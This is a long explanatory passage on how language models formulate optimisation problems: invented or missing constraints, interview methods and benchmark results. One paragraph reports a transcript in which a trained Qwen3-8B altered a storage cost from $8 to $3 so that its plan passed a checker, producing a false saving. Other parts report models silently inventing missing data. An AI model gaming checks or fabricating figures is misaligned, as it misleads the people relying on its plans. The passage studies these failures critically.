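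The table gives the percentage of the 284 test problems that each language model repaired.

| Language model | Feasible plan | Feasible plan that passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training on similar problems | 97.2 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5 | 30.3 |
| Average of 22 off-the-shelf models | 27.6 | 21.3 |

Ao and colleagues conclude that roughly one in four feasible repairs violates supply-chain theory. That figure is probably too high, because three of the 22 models failed the checks mainly by answering in the wrong format. The other 19 passed 86.7% of the time on average. All the models tested are also at least one generation old.

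The checks assume particular operating policies. One fails a plan if the shop's average stock exceeds a quarter of average demand per period while the stages behind it hold almost nothing. A furniture shop that displays everything it sells might choose to hold its stock this way. Ao and colleagues accept that firms with other priorities would need other checks, and advise organisations to write down what they consider a sensible plan. Customer demand was known in advance in every problem, so the experiment does not show whether language models add enough safety stock, or any at all.

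A transcript that Ao and colleagues published shows how a language model can pass the checks without improving the plan. The inserted error was a capacity limit, which the trained Qwen3-8B raised. The checker then flagged the plan because the shop held 45.2 units at a storage cost of $8 each while the warehouse held only 12.3 at $3. Qwen3-8B changed the shop's storage cost to $3, and the plan passed every check, including the one meant to catch altered costs. The $8 was presumably correct, so the fall in total cost from $12,487 to $11,832 was not a real saving. A system that can edit an optimisation model should need a person's approval to change costs or policies.

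Baek and colleagues had language models place the orders themselves in 1,320 simulated inventory problems. They told the models the profit on each sale and the cost of storage, from which the models could work out the critical ratio. When that ratio rose from 50% to 95%, the share of periods that Gemini 3 Flash ended with stock left over rose from 73.6% to 76.4%, compared with a rise from 47.0% to 59.7% for a standard ordering formula. Delivery delays keep either method from matching the ratio exactly, but Gemini seems to have kept about the same safety stock whatever a shortage cost. Most of the five older models that Zhao and colleagues tested showed a related bias, ordering too close to average demand, as people tend to do.

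Calculation was a large part of the problem for older models. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o choose orders directly and compared it with a system in which a language model questioned a simulated manager and a conventional algorithm set the orders. The second system's costs were 32.1% lower, and giving GPT-4o all the correct figures did not significantly improve its results.

Current models can do much better when they can write and run code. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 34 inventory problems, one at a time, with all the costs and rules stated. On 33 of them, its ordering rule was at least as good as the best published method in the comparison, to within 0.1%. Baek deliberately left formulation out of the test, so GPT-5.6 Sol never had to decide whether customers would wait or what a shortage should cost. A wholesaler's brief that mentions neither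 would leave both decisions to the language model. If it decided wrongly, she could still lose the builders as customers, even with a near-optimal ordering rule for the policy it chose.

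## Constraints that language models add without being asked

A language model can also add an invented constraint, which is one that nothing in the brief, the facts, the law or the owner's policy supports. Requiring the furniture workshop to make exactly nine items a week is an invented constraint, whereas requiring it to make whole cabinets is correct even though the brief leaves that out. An invented constraint rules out plans the business could have used, and the best plan may be among them.

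### "At most" turned into "exactly"

The workshop's "room for 9 items a week" sets a maximum. If a language model writes x + y = 9 instead of x + y ≤ 9, the best plan changes from three benches and five cabinets, which earns 3,400 euros, to six benches and three cabinets, which earns 3,300. The solver still reports an optimal plan and no error, and the plan may even look good because it fills all nine places.

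The loss is only 100 euros a week, but the equality also distorts the answers to other questions. Suppose the owner wants to know what more or less room would do to her income:

| Places | Best income with "at most" (euros) | Best income with "exactly" (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| 9 | 3,400 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 3,400 | 3,400 |

If she relied on the last column, she might pay up to 100 euros a week for a tenth place that is worth nothing to her. In that column, her income also falls when she goes from eight places to nine. That cannot happen with a real maximum, because she could leave the extra place empty.

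The equality can also leave the model with no solution. In a week with only 35 working hours, the workshop cannot make nine items, because even nine benches take 36 hours. With the correct constraint, it makes seven benches and one cabinet and earns 2,600 euros.

A language model can also turn a preference into a hard constraint. If the owner says she likes to make about as many benches as cabinets, and the language model writes x = y, the best plan is four of each, which earns 3,200 euros. *OptArgus* therefore instructs its constraint-checking agent to examine how strong each constraint is, as well as what it covers.

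### Routes that return to the depot

Routes in textbook problems usually end where they began, so a language model may add a return trip to a brief that doesn't mention one. A sample problem in *OPT-Engine* can illustrate the effect. A delivery service starts in city A, visits B, C and D and returns to A. The distances in kilometres are 184.2 from A to B, 71.6 from A to C, 94.6 from A to D, 126.8 from B to C, 94.5 from B to D and 64.0 from C to D.

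The sample problem states that the vehicle returns. If a brief left this out, the best route would depend on what the modeller assumed:

| Assumption | Best route | Distance to the last stop | Distance including the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle returns to A | A, C, B, D | 292.9 km | 387.5 km |
| The vehicle stays at the last stop | A, C, D, B | 230.1 km | 414.3 km |

If the driver goes home from the last stop, the invented return makes the route 62.8 km longer than necessary, not counting the return leg itself. A solver that counts the return leg also has no reason to prefer this direction over the reverse, which is 85.8 km too long. Leaving out a return that the firm does need would add only 26.8 km. The driver would probably notice that mistake on the first evening, but might follow a route planned around an invented return for months.

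### Supply assumed equal to demand

Gurobi's *I blindly assume that supply and demand are equal*, a page of advice from the solver's maker, describes an invented constraint that usually does cause an error. A company wants to move supplies between seven distribution centres at the lowest cost so that each has what it needs. The page gives the figures for three of them:

| Centre | Holds | Needs | Surplus |
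|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 119 | −22 |
| 2 | 458 | 275 | 183 |
| 3 | 473 | 36 | 437 |
| Total | 1,028 | 430 | 598 |

Let xᵢⱼ be the number of units that centre i sends to centre j, sᵢ what centre i holds and dᵢ what it needs. According to Gurobi, a language model might propose that every centre should end up with exactly what it needs:

```
Σⱼ xᵢⱼ − Σⱼ xⱼᵢ = sᵢ − dᵢ     for each centre i
```

The left side is what the centre sends minus what it receives. If we add up these equations for all the centres, every transfer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side comes to zero:

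```
0 = Σᵢ sᵢ − Σᵢ dᵢ
```

The equations can therefore hold only if total supply equals total need. The three centres have a supply of 1,028 units and a need of 430, so the equations could not hold if these were the whole network. With all seven centres, the equations could hold only if the other four were short of exactly 598 units in total.

The brief asks only that each centre has the supplies it needs, so the constraint should be an inequality:

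```
Σⱼ xᵢⱼ − Σⱼ xⱼᵢ ≤ sᵢ − dᵢ     for each centre i
```

For centre 1 the right side is −22, so it must receive at least 22 more units than it sends. Centre 2 can send up to 183 more units than it receives, and centre 3 up to 437. The solver then looks for the cheapest way to get 22 units to centre 1, and the rest stay where they are.

Gurobi fixes this by adding the sentence "Note that supply and demand are not equal" to the prompt. This helps someone who has already found the mistake, but a first-time user would have no reason to write it. The sentence also doesn't specify which is larger. If total need exceeded total supply, the inequality would be infeasible too, and the company would have to decide which centres receive less than they need.

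A language model can sometimes correct the mistake itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a problem with seven warehouses that hold 1,793 units and need 1,494. Their trained language model first wrote equalities, and the solver reported that the optimisation model was infeasible. In a later attempt, the language model worked out that shipments between the warehouses cancel out in the total, and it changed each equality to "at least".

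The mistake would not have shown up in balanced data, where total supply equals total need. In that case, no centre can end up with more than it needs without leaving another short, so the equalities and the inequalities allow exactly the same plans. A company that tested the wrong version on a balanced month could therefore miss the mistake until a month with a surplus.

### Invented numbers and borrowed rules

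A language model may also make up data. Zhang and colleagues found that when a problem lacked numbers, OpenAI's o-series reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 often supplied plausible ones while writing the optimisation model. In the OptMATH collection, which the researchers worked with, 48 of the test problems (29%) had missing numbers.

In one example, an airline assigns six types of aircraft to seven routes. The problem needs 42 capacities and 42 costs, but the text gives only six capacities and three costs, followed by phrases such as "and so on". The repaired version adds 75 numbers in the right range, but all 39 new costs end in three identical digits, such as 3,555, 3,666 and 3,777, and all 36 new capacities are multiples of five. A reader might notice these patterns in the table but would not see them in the finished flight plan.

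Zhang and colleagues made use of this habit. They had o4-mini look for gaps in 2,700 training problems. It flagged 180 as incomplete and filled in the missing values, which specialists then checked. This is reasonable for exercises, where any consistent numbers will do. But an airline that followed the resulting plan would be choosing its aircraft based on costs that nobody had measured.

Language models add some invented numbers as technical constants. If a language model chooses the 2,000 in the hinge wholesaler's minimum-order constraint, 200u ≤ q ≤ 2,000u, without asking, it also bans an order of 2,500. Zhang and colleagues warn about the same problem in one of their hints for factory scheduling, where too small a constant rules out workable schedules.

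A language model can also take a rule from a similar problem and apply it too widely. A standard way to stop a delivery route from splitting into separate loops is to number the stops and require the numbers to rise along the route. The rule has to exempt the starting point, because the numbers cannot keep rising when the vehicle returns there. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B often left out the exemption, which made every round trip impossible.

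Written hints can also introduce invented constraints. GPT-5 wrote a hint for diet problems that recommended setting output equal to the requirement, or imposing some other minimum, so that the cheapest plan would not be to do nothing. A later revision replaced the equality with "at least" and warned that doing nothing is sometimes a valid answer. On IndustryOR, automatically generated hints lowered GPT-5's first-attempt accuracy from 82.7% to 65.7%, while hints from specialists raised it to 83.6%. Zhang and colleagues do not break down the additional errors, so it is unclear how many were invented constraints. Unsuitable hints do not always lower accuracy. On Mamo-Complex, accuracy was 72.6% with hints for randomly chosen types of problem and 70.0% without hints.

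Kong and colleagues try to prevent this kind of borrowing in AlphaOPT. Each lesson in the system's library has a condition specifying when it applies, and the system narrows that condition if the lesson turns up on problems it doesn't fit.

### How missing and invented constraints show up

An added constraint can never improve the best result, because it only removes plans, as the whole-unit requirement did in the workshop. Leaving out a constraint can never make the best result worse. The two mistakes therefore tend to show up differently:

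| | Missing constraint | Invented constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Reported result | As good as the true best, or better | As good as the true best, or worse |
| Most obvious failure | The model is unbounded | The model is infeasible |
| Recommended plan | May be impossible or unacceptable | Possible, if nothing else is wrong |
| Who is likely to notice | Whoever has to carry out the plan | Someone who knows a better plan |

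An invented constraint can be hard to notice because it usually leads to an ordinary-looking plan, while a missing limit often leads to an extreme answer, such as Dantzig's 200 bouillon cubes. The joiner can easily build six benches and three cabinets, so the owner would discover the mistake only if she remembered a week in which she made three benches and five cabinets and earned more than the supposed maximum.

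Sometimes the result is strange enough to reveal the mistake. In another problem from Zhang and colleagues, a timber company buys wood each quarter and either sells it at once or stores it. Storage costs 70 yuan per cubic metre plus 100 for each quarter in store. The language model charged the 70 yuan even on timber sold in the quarter it was bought. In winter, this turned a profit of 15 yuan per cubic metre into a loss of 55, and the best plan was to buy nothing. The program ran without errors, but the profit of zero led the language model to find and correct its mistake. If the mistaken charge had been 7 yuan instead of 70, the winter trade would still have been profitable and the mistake much harder to notice.

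A missing constraint and an invented one can also cancel out. Suppose local buyers take at most four cabinets a week, and the language model omits this limit but adds a requirement to make exactly nine items. The best plan is then six benches and three cabinets for 3,300 euros, which is the correct answer. The optimisation model still contains two errors, and either could produce a wrong answer if prices or hours change.

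### Why language models add constraints

Constraints seem to be the hardest part of an optimisation model to get right. *ORThought* (2025), which studies logistics problems, found more errors in constraints than in variables or objectives with all three methods it compared. Language models may invent constraints because they reproduce familiar formulations. If supply equals demand in most of the transport problems in its training data, a model would tend to write an equality constraint.

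*OPT-Engine* provides some evidence for this explanation. Its program generates problems of ten standard types at adjustable levels of difficulty, with ten problems at each level, and a solver computes the correct answers. On the unmodified problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote solver code that gave the right answer for 80–92% of travelling salesman problems (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) and 92–96% of knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit).

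The researchers then changed the problems in three ways. Harder wording made little difference, and neither did adding a constant to the objective. Accuracy fell substantially only when they added constraints:

| Problem | Added constraints |
|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | One road is closed, and the route must use exactly one of two others |
| Knapsack | Take exactly one of items 1 and 2; taking item 3 lowers the weight limit by 2 kg |
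| Inventory | A maximum order on one day and a minimum stock on another |

The added rules need no new variables and barely change the size of the problem, so the researchers conclude that language models often rely on patterns from standard textbook versions instead of reasoning about the constraints. However, the failures they describe involve omitted constraints, not invented ones. Each added rule also gave the models another chance to make a mistake, and conditions such as "exactly one of" may be harder to translate than a weight limit. Each level had ten problems, so a single failure changes the accuracy by ten percentage points.

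A better test for invented constraints would remove a rule from a familiar problem, for instance by specifying that the travelling salesman does not return to his starting point. If language models copy familiar patterns, they should put the rule back, but if they only struggle with extra conditions, they should find the shorter problem easier. *OPT-Engine* did not try this. Shen's blog post *A Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Request Missing Information* (2025) describes a similar test using mathematics questions with a necessary condition deleted. It reports that language models tend to assume something in place of the missing condition and answer anyway. This fits the idea that they copy familiar patterns, though a school-style question is also a strong hint that an answer exists.

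Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) provide more direct evidence on memory in *When Words Change the Model*. They disguised ten well-known puzzles and planning problems, plus Sudoku, without changing their structure. A car factory, for example, became a maker of knapsacks. Claude 4 modelled all the original versions correctly. On the disguised versions, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 tied for the best score, 8 out of 11. When misleading sentences were also added, the best score fell to 5.

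In the disguised Sudoku, the misleading sentence used the word "maximise", and the language models added an objective to a puzzle that only needs a valid solution. This is close to inventing a constraint, but "maximise" does mean making something as large as possible, so a careful human might have done the same. The sample is also tiny, the researchers judged the answers by hand, and the language models are old.

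These results and those of *OPT-Engine*, where new wording did no harm, are both consistent with language models doing well when they recognise a problem and worse when they don't. *OPT-Engine* never hid the familiar problem in that test, and its hardest wording included the term "canonical TSP" (travelling salesman problem).

Training material may also teach the habit directly. One of *OPT-Engine*'s templates asks for a shipping plan that does not exceed any warehouse's supply, but its reference model requires each warehouse to ship everything it has. This doesn't change the answer, because total supply always equals total demand in these problems. But a language model trained on such pairs could learn to treat "not exceeding" as "equal to". DeepSeek-V3.2 solved all the unmodified problems of this type, but they don't test whether it would write equalities for a company with surplus stock.

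How developers reward language models could be another cause. Zhang and colleagues' training gives credit only for a program that runs and prints the correct optimal value, so a model gets full credit for a lucky guess at missing data but none for pointing out that the data is missing. They filled the gaps in the 180 incomplete problems, which should have weakened this incentive, but other developers may not have been as careful.

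### The case for defaults

A language model needs to add some constraints to be useful. Even the corrected model of the distribution centres assumes several things that the brief does not state: that surplus stock can stay where it is at no cost, that every centre can ship to every other, and that nothing gets lost on the way. A company that had to confirm each of these before seeing a plan would probably give up, and most of its answers would match the assumptions anyway.

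Defaults also make it easier to find out what people want. The workshop's owner can look at a plan with five cabinets and object that she has never sold more than four. A provisional number can help in the same way if it is clearly labelled. An airline planner who sees that a cost of 3,555 is a placeholder can replace it.

When two readings are about equally likely, it is usually better to choose the one that rules out fewer plans, because the owner is more likely to notice if it is wrong. Suppose she wants exactly nine items every week, perhaps to fill her showroom, but the language model writes "at most nine". She gets a plan with eight and can complain. If she doesn't need exactly nine but the model writes "exactly nine", she gets a plan with nine and has no reason to suspect that a better one exists.

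The advice does not apply where wrongly leaving out a constraint could hurt someone or break the law. A planner who is unsure whether a driver needs a second break should include it until somebody has checked. An unnecessary break takes 45 minutes, and the planner can mark the constraint as unconfirmed so it does not become permanent.

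## Asking the user about missing constraints

A language model can work out that cabinets come in whole units and look up a working-time rule, but only the workshop's owner can tell it how many cabinets her customers will buy. The model has to notice that the brief omits this, ask a question she can answer, and keep asking until it has all the important constraints. In recent tests, language models often stopped asking too soon.

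### How many gaps language models ask about

Ge and colleagues made the briefs for their benchmark, OR-Clarify, by hiding parts of complete optimisation problems. They split each problem into single facts and left the business setting and all the numbers visible. Facts about the objective, constraints and assumptions could be hidden unless the visible text already settled them. They randomly hid about half of these and used the remaining facts as the brief. Unlike AMAO's flawed descriptions, the briefs contain no planted errors that might make a reader suspicious, so they are closer to the workshop's brief.

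The benchmark has 100 briefs with 178 hidden requirements, between one and five per brief. Ge and colleagues sorted these by severity:

| Severity | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking: can change the problem itself | 75 | Whether a route ends where it began |
| Substantive: can leave the model incomplete or wrong | 83 | Whether unmet demand carries a penalty |
| Secondary: affects the details | 20 | Whether a vehicle's schedule may run from one day into the next |

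The blocking and substantive requirements count as core, and 94 of the briefs lack at least one of them.

The language model under test sees only the brief and the conversation. A simulated user knows the hidden facts but answers only what it is asked. The conversation ends when the tested model declares that it is ready to formulate, or after 20 turns. A separate judge then reads the transcript and counts a requirement as recovered only if the tested model specifically asked about it, or asked the user to confirm an assumption about it, before declaring itself ready. A general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" does not count, and neither does a question that only comes close to the requirement. The score measures whether a model asks, so it does not show whether the requirement would end up in the finished optimisation model.

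In one version of the test, the questions are open. In the other, each question comes with three suggested answers and a fourth option that lets the user write a correction. These are the multiple-choice results, averaged over five runs per brief:

| Language model | Runs that recovered all core requirements | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 0.46 | 2.9 |
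| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.9% | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 43.4% | 0.71 | 2.0 |

Open questions gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.8 again reached 58.3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 47.2%, and the other two models just under 50%. With an average of 1.8 hidden requirements per brief, Claude Opus 4.8 silently assumed an answer to about a quarter of them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro to almost 40%. Newer models may do better.

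The test may still be easier than real work in one respect, because every hidden fact is one that a problem's writer thought to include. Few writers would mention that a workshop has clamps for only three cabinets, so OR-Clarify probably contains few local facts of this kind.

### InterOPT's running list of gaps

Ge and colleagues also built InterOPT, a procedure that makes a language model keep track of the information it lacks. Each turn has two stages.

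In the first stage, the language model reads the brief, the conversation and its existing list of gaps. It looks for further gaps under six headings: objectives and trade-offs, the scope of the decision, operational constraints, time boundaries, relationships between things or decisions, and whether each policy is hard or soft. It can add up to three gaps per turn and must give evidence for each. For the workshop, it might note that the brief gives the income from a cabinet but not how many will sell.

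In the second stage, the language model either drafts three questions, each tied to an open gap on the list, or declares itself ready. If it drafts questions, a selection step picks one, giving priority to questions that could change the objective, then the constraints, then the scope of the decision. Once the user has seen the question, the program marks the gap as asked, though it may remain unresolved if the answer was vague.

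The next table shows how InterOPT did on multiple-choice questions with DeepSeek V4 Pro, including two cut-down versions:

| Method | Runs that recovered all core requirements | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base protocol | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| InterOPT without the list of gaps | 56.4% | 0.61 | 3.5 |
| InterOPT without the second stage | 61.5% | 0.46 | 4.9 |
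| Full InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

The full version asked ten questions to find fewer than two hidden requirements on average. Some of the extra questions might have been useful with a real client, who could have more to mention, but the returns clearly diminish. If every question costs 50 euros, as in the earlier workshop example, moving from the base protocol to InterOPT without its second stage costs about 1,150 euros for each additional complete run, meaning one that finds every hidden requirement. Moving from there to the full version costs about 4,300 euros for each additional complete run. Asking ten questions in a single sitting would probably cost less than interrupting someone ten times, but a firm should still know what an incomplete model would cost it before it pays for the last five questions.

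InterOPT did less well with open questions. It recovered all core requirements in 53.8% of runs and asked 4.8 questions on average. The judge found that it stopped too early in 203 of 500 runs (40.6%). This can happen because the language model can declare itself ready while its own list still has open gaps. Ge and colleagues also tried a simpler method in which a separate reviewer had to approve the decision to stop. With open questions, this cut silent assumptions from 0.68 to 0.42 per run, but full recovery rose only from 47.2% to 49.4%.

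### ORPilot's interview

The best result with open questions came from a simpler method, described in *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026). The system interviews the user before it does any modelling. It asks at most one question per turn and updates a summary of the problem after every answer. It can finish the interview only when the objective, decisions, constraints and data requirements are all clear, and it then shows the user the summary to correct.

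Ge and colleagues ran ORPilot's interview on its own on OR-Clarify, using DeepSeek V4 Pro. It recovered all core requirements in 58.3% of runs and asked an average of 4.9 questions, about as many as InterOPT. It left only 0.27 silent assumptions per run, matching Claude Opus 4.8 without special instructions. One likely reason for the low number is that the interviewer has to cover a fixed set of topics before it can stop.

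Xie published a complete interview about an invented supply chain with 50 factories, 50 distribution centres and 500 customers. The interviewer asked nine questions. One, about which types of location were involved, was redundant because the user had already named all three. More usefully, the interviewer asked whether there were any other requirements, such as serving every customer in full or producing a minimum amount. The user replied that all demand had to be met, which nobody had mentioned before that question.

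The interviewer's summary wrongly assumed that production costs, storage limits and revenues varied from month to month, and it wrongly allowed for stock at the start of the first month. When the interviewer asked whether it had missed anything, the user corrected all of these errors in one reply. OR-Clarify gives no credit for such a general question, but the question worked here because the user had a detailed summary to disagree with.

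The person who typed the user's answers knew how optimisation models work, because they pointed out costs that "don't have to be indexed over periods". The workshop's owner probably wouldn't notice an unnecessary time index. Xie's accuracy figures don't show how well the interview works either, because they come from a separate mode for ready-made problem texts.

In the next step of the same example, ORPilot asked the user for twelve data files and described the columns of each. It noted in the production-capacity file's description that missing rows would mean unlimited capacity. The user placed the files in the folder and typed "Ready". If one factory's row for August had been missing, the optimisation model would have let that factory produce any amount that month. A busy user could easily overlook this assumption among twelve file descriptions, so asking directly about any missing row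 would be safer.

### SAILOR's search for unsupported numbers

InterOPT and ORPilot ask questions before any optimisation model exists. SAILOR, the program by Sadeghi and colleagues that varies unsupported numbers to see which ones matter, needs a first version of the model. When it compares the numbers in the code with the brief, it matches "40.0" to "40" but not to "forty", so it may ask about a number the user has already given in words. It gives each guessed number a range, initially from a hundredth of the guess to 100 times it, and solves the model again with values from that range. It then asks the question with the highest score, puts the answer into the code and repeats the calculation.

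The score combines uncertainty with importance:

```
score = expected fall in uncertainty × (0.5 + 0.5 s)
```

Here s is an importance score between 0 and 1. It depends mainly on how far the optimal value moves and partly on which constraints are binding. The loop ends when the program has settled every number, when several rounds bring no progress, or after 30 questions.

Suppose the workshop's owner had left out both her hours and her number of places, and the language model had guessed 47 hours and 9 places. Adding or removing one place would leave the best income at 3,400 euros, while adding or removing one hour would change it by 100 euros, so the program should ask about the hours first. But over SAILOR's initial range, the best income varies from 0 to 3,500 euros with the number of places and from 0 to 4,500 euros with the hours, so both numbers look important. This wide range may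 be another reason ranking the questions barely affected accuracy in the experiment. A further reason is that s can at most double a question's score.

Across all 1,723 test problems, asking questions raised the share of correct optimal values from about 20% to about 73%, weighting each collection by its size. This slightly overstates the benefit of the questions, because the language model could also revise its other guesses after each answer. On ComplexLP, the hardest collection, the share rose from 5.7% to 27.0%. It was only 46.0% even with the complete original descriptions, so many of the errors there were not caused by missing information.

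Sadeghi and colleagues admit that their test is circular. They varied each number, solved the problem again and hid the numbers with the largest effect, but SAILOR uses much the same calculation to decide what to ask. They suggest hiding numbers at random instead. The simulated user also gave more information than the program requested, such as the exact value when asked only whether it was above 40, so the average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions is probably too low for real conversations.

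SAILOR would flag an invented number such as the hinge wholesaler's maximum order of 2,000. It would not detect that the workshop can sell only four cabinets, because a missing constraint leaves no number in the code to check. A careful modeller could list the gaps before writing the model and check for unsupported numbers afterwards.

### Reacting to a proposed plan

People often find it easier to say what is wrong with a plan than to list its requirements in advance. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested how much it helps to let people point out what is wrong. The task was to assign each of ten San Francisco schools one of three start times. This allows 59,049 schedules, far too many for a principal or parent to compare.

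GPT-4.1 played 436 stakeholders. They all cared about the start time of one school, the number of pupils starting at once and the average change from the current schedule, but weighted these differently. Half spoke vaguely ("mornings are hard for families") and half gave figures. A second copy adjusted the optimisation model and proposed schedules. The table shows how often stakeholders got the best possible schedule by their own standards.

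| Stakeholders | One message | One message, told to share everything | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 15.6% | 19.3% | 56.9% |
| Precise | 17.9% | 33.5% | 73.4% |
| All | 16.7% | 26.3% | 65.1% |

The middle column matters most for people who write briefs. Even when the simulated stakeholders tried to include everything, they usually left something out. Some asked for a later start but did not object to crowding until they saw a schedule that caused it.

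Part of the gain comes from having several attempts. The conversations lasted 6.5 turns on average, and the stakeholders had a tool for checking whether a schedule was the best they could get. Vague stakeholders whose tool gave only a yes or no succeeded in 44.0% of conversations, while precise ones with detailed feedback succeeded in 76.1%. A real principal has no such tool and might accept the second proposal. The experiment was also about preferences more than hard limits, so it is only indirect evidence about missing constraints.

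Still, seeing plans seems to matter. Ge and colleagues tested an adaptation of this approach on OR-Clarify without the solver or the proposed schedules. It recovered all core requirements in 48.9% of runs, barely more than the base protocol's 47.2%. The adaptation also lacked the original's knowledge of the school problem, so the missing schedules may not be the only reason for the small gain.

A conversation can also remove a constraint that should stay. In one of Drossman and colleagues' examples, a version of the system that wrote its own code offered to leave some schools without any start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the program dropped the requirement for one school. A user who wants a better plan will tend to accept such offers, so a language model should not offer to drop entailed constraints. Another version could only fix or forbid start times, change priorities, cap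 a total or undo its own changes, so it could not remove this requirement. It found the best schedule in 65.1% of conversations, compared with 54.8% for the version that wrote its own code.

### Wording, order and stopping

The workshop owner should be able to answer every question without knowing what a constraint is. "If you made five cabinets every week, would they all sell?" is better than "Is there an upper bound on y?" It is also better than "I assume all the cabinets sell, is that right?", which makes it easy to agree without thinking.

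Suggested answers save the user effort, but the user also needs an option to reject them all. When the base protocol offered this as a fourth option, none of the three suggestions fitted in 132 of the 1,129 answers that Ge and colleagues checked, or 12%. Without it, the simulated user had to pick the closest wrong answer when no suggestion fitted, and full recovery was 44.7% instead of 50.6%. The option may not explain the whole gap, because the questions also differed between the two versions. A real user should also be able to answer "I don't know".

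The language model should ask about exceptions separately. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested older language models on explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The models reliably met 41.1% of requirements that the prompt left out, but only 22.9% of those that applied under particular conditions. After the owner gives her usual hours, the language model could ask whether any weeks are different.

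The first question should settle the objective, because the other questions depend on it. If the owner cares more about a free Friday than about income, every other wrong guess does a different amount of harm. The language model can then start with the missing constraint where a wrong guess has the largest expected loss, and solve the optimisation model again after each answer.

#### A conversation with the workshop's owner

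Suppose the owner has confirmed that she wants the highest income. The current best plan is three benches and five cabinets, so the language model asks whether five cabinets would sell every week. She says she has never sold more than four in a week.

Next it asks whether finished furniture stays in the workshop and suggests three answers: no, everything leaves each week; yes, and it takes up some of the nine places; or yes, but somewhere else. She can also write her own answer or say she doesn't know. She picks the second answer and explains that she keeps two benches in reserve.

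The third question is whether one person works all 47 hours and whether a collective agreement limits those hours. She says one joiner works them all, but she would have to ask her accountant about the agreement. The language model solves the problem with 47 hours and again with 40 and gets the same plan, so it can continue and list the limit as unconfirmed.

| Answer | Change to the model | Best plan | Income (euros) |
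|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 3 benches, 5 cabinets | 3,400 |
| At most four cabinets sell | y ≤ 4 | 6 benches, 3 cabinets | 3,300 |
| Two benches stay in reserve | x + y ≤ 7 | 3 benches, 4 cabinets | 2,900 |
| Legal hours unknown | None, since the plan takes 40 hours | 3 benches, 4 cabinets | 2,900 |

The language model then shows her the plan with a short list of its assumptions, including that she has no contract to deliver a fixed number of benches. It asks what would go wrong if she followed the plan next week. She objects that she has clamps for only three cabinets at a time.

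The language model then asks how long a cabinet stays in the clamps. The answer is one day, so the clamps can handle far more than four cabinets a week and the plan doesn't need to change. If the model had turned the owner's true statement into the constraint y ≤ 3 without asking, it would have imposed a limit that doesn't exist and lowered her income to 2,700 euros.

#### Deciding when to stop

OR-Clarify's results show that a language model's own judgement of whether it is ready to write the optimisation model is unreliable. A stricter rule is to go through the list of gaps and stop asking questions only when each gap has an answer, is not worth asking about, or is listed among the assumptions shown to the user. Unconfirmed legal and safety limits should stay on the list until somebody has checked them, even if they don't change the current plan. In the workshop example, the accountant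 still has to confirm that the joiner is allowed to work 40 hours.

The brief should record the user's answers in exact terms, such as "two finished benches stay in the workshop" rather than "keep enough in reserve", which leaves the next reader to guess how many. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from office, programming and other computer tasks. They observed that language models often made confident wrong assumptions when given a vague phrase such as "the file", but sometimes noticed the gap and asked when the information was removed completely.

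More answers also give the language model more requirements to handle. In Yang and colleagues' tests, performance fell by as much as 19% as the prompt listed more requirements. Those language models are old and the tasks were not optimisation, but the risk is a good reason to check that the finished optimisation model reflects every answer.

### Users who don't know or lose patience

The main objection to asking is that people may be unable or unwilling to answer. The engineer Ferrari and colleagues interviewed did not know what his own purchasing norm required. When asked whether schools shared bus routes, one of Drossman and colleagues' simulated principals said she wasn't involved in the details. Pressing such a person for an answer would probably produce a guess, which is worse than leaving the constraint unspecified because a guess looks like a fact.

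If the user answers "I don't know", the language model can still test whether the missing information would change the plan, as with the joiner's hours, and if it would, ask who might know. It can also ask about the user's experience instead of asking for a rule. For example, an owner who can't state a limit on sales may well remember the last time a cabinet stood unsold for a month.

Users' impatience with questions is harder to deal with. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking a question: it interrupts someone, it delays the work, and too many questions reduce the user's trust. They argue for these drawbacks but do not measure them on people. In their experiments, the benefit of asking depended on how much information was missing. On one set of tasks, letting Claude Opus 4.5 ask questions raised its success rate by 13.2 percentage points when one piece of information was missing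 and by 41.9 points when two were. They also found that GPT-5.2 tended to ask too many questions and Gemini models too few, so a limit on questions that suits one language model may not suit another.

The simulated users in these experiments never tired of answering questions. OR-Clarify's user could always supply the hidden fact, SAILOR's user gave exact numbers, and Drossman and colleagues' stakeholders could check any schedule against their own preferences. These conditions make asking look better than it would be with a busy manager. Ten questions may be realistic for a factory that will use the optimisation model for years, but the workshop's owner might stop replying after three, so questions about the gaps that would cost the business most have to come first.

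Drossman and colleagues describe work with real people, though without language models. An earlier attempt to optimise school start times in Boston failed because the people affected felt excluded. In San Francisco, researchers instead gave principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators interactive spreadsheets so they could explore the trade-offs and agree on a schedule. These people had a strong interest in the outcome and could see the effect of each choice immediately. A manager who is asked ten questions before seeing any plan has less reason to keep answering, which is another argument for showing a provisional plan after the first two or three answers.

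## Checking a finished model for missing and invented constraints

Once the questions are over, the workshop's owner has an optimisation model, a plan and an expected income, but she can't tell from these whether the model contains the right constraints. Researchers usually grade language models by comparing the optimal value of each one's optimisation model with an answer key. A business has no answer key, and an optimisation model can have the correct optimal value even if it lacks a constraint or contains an invented one.

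### Why the right optimal value proves little

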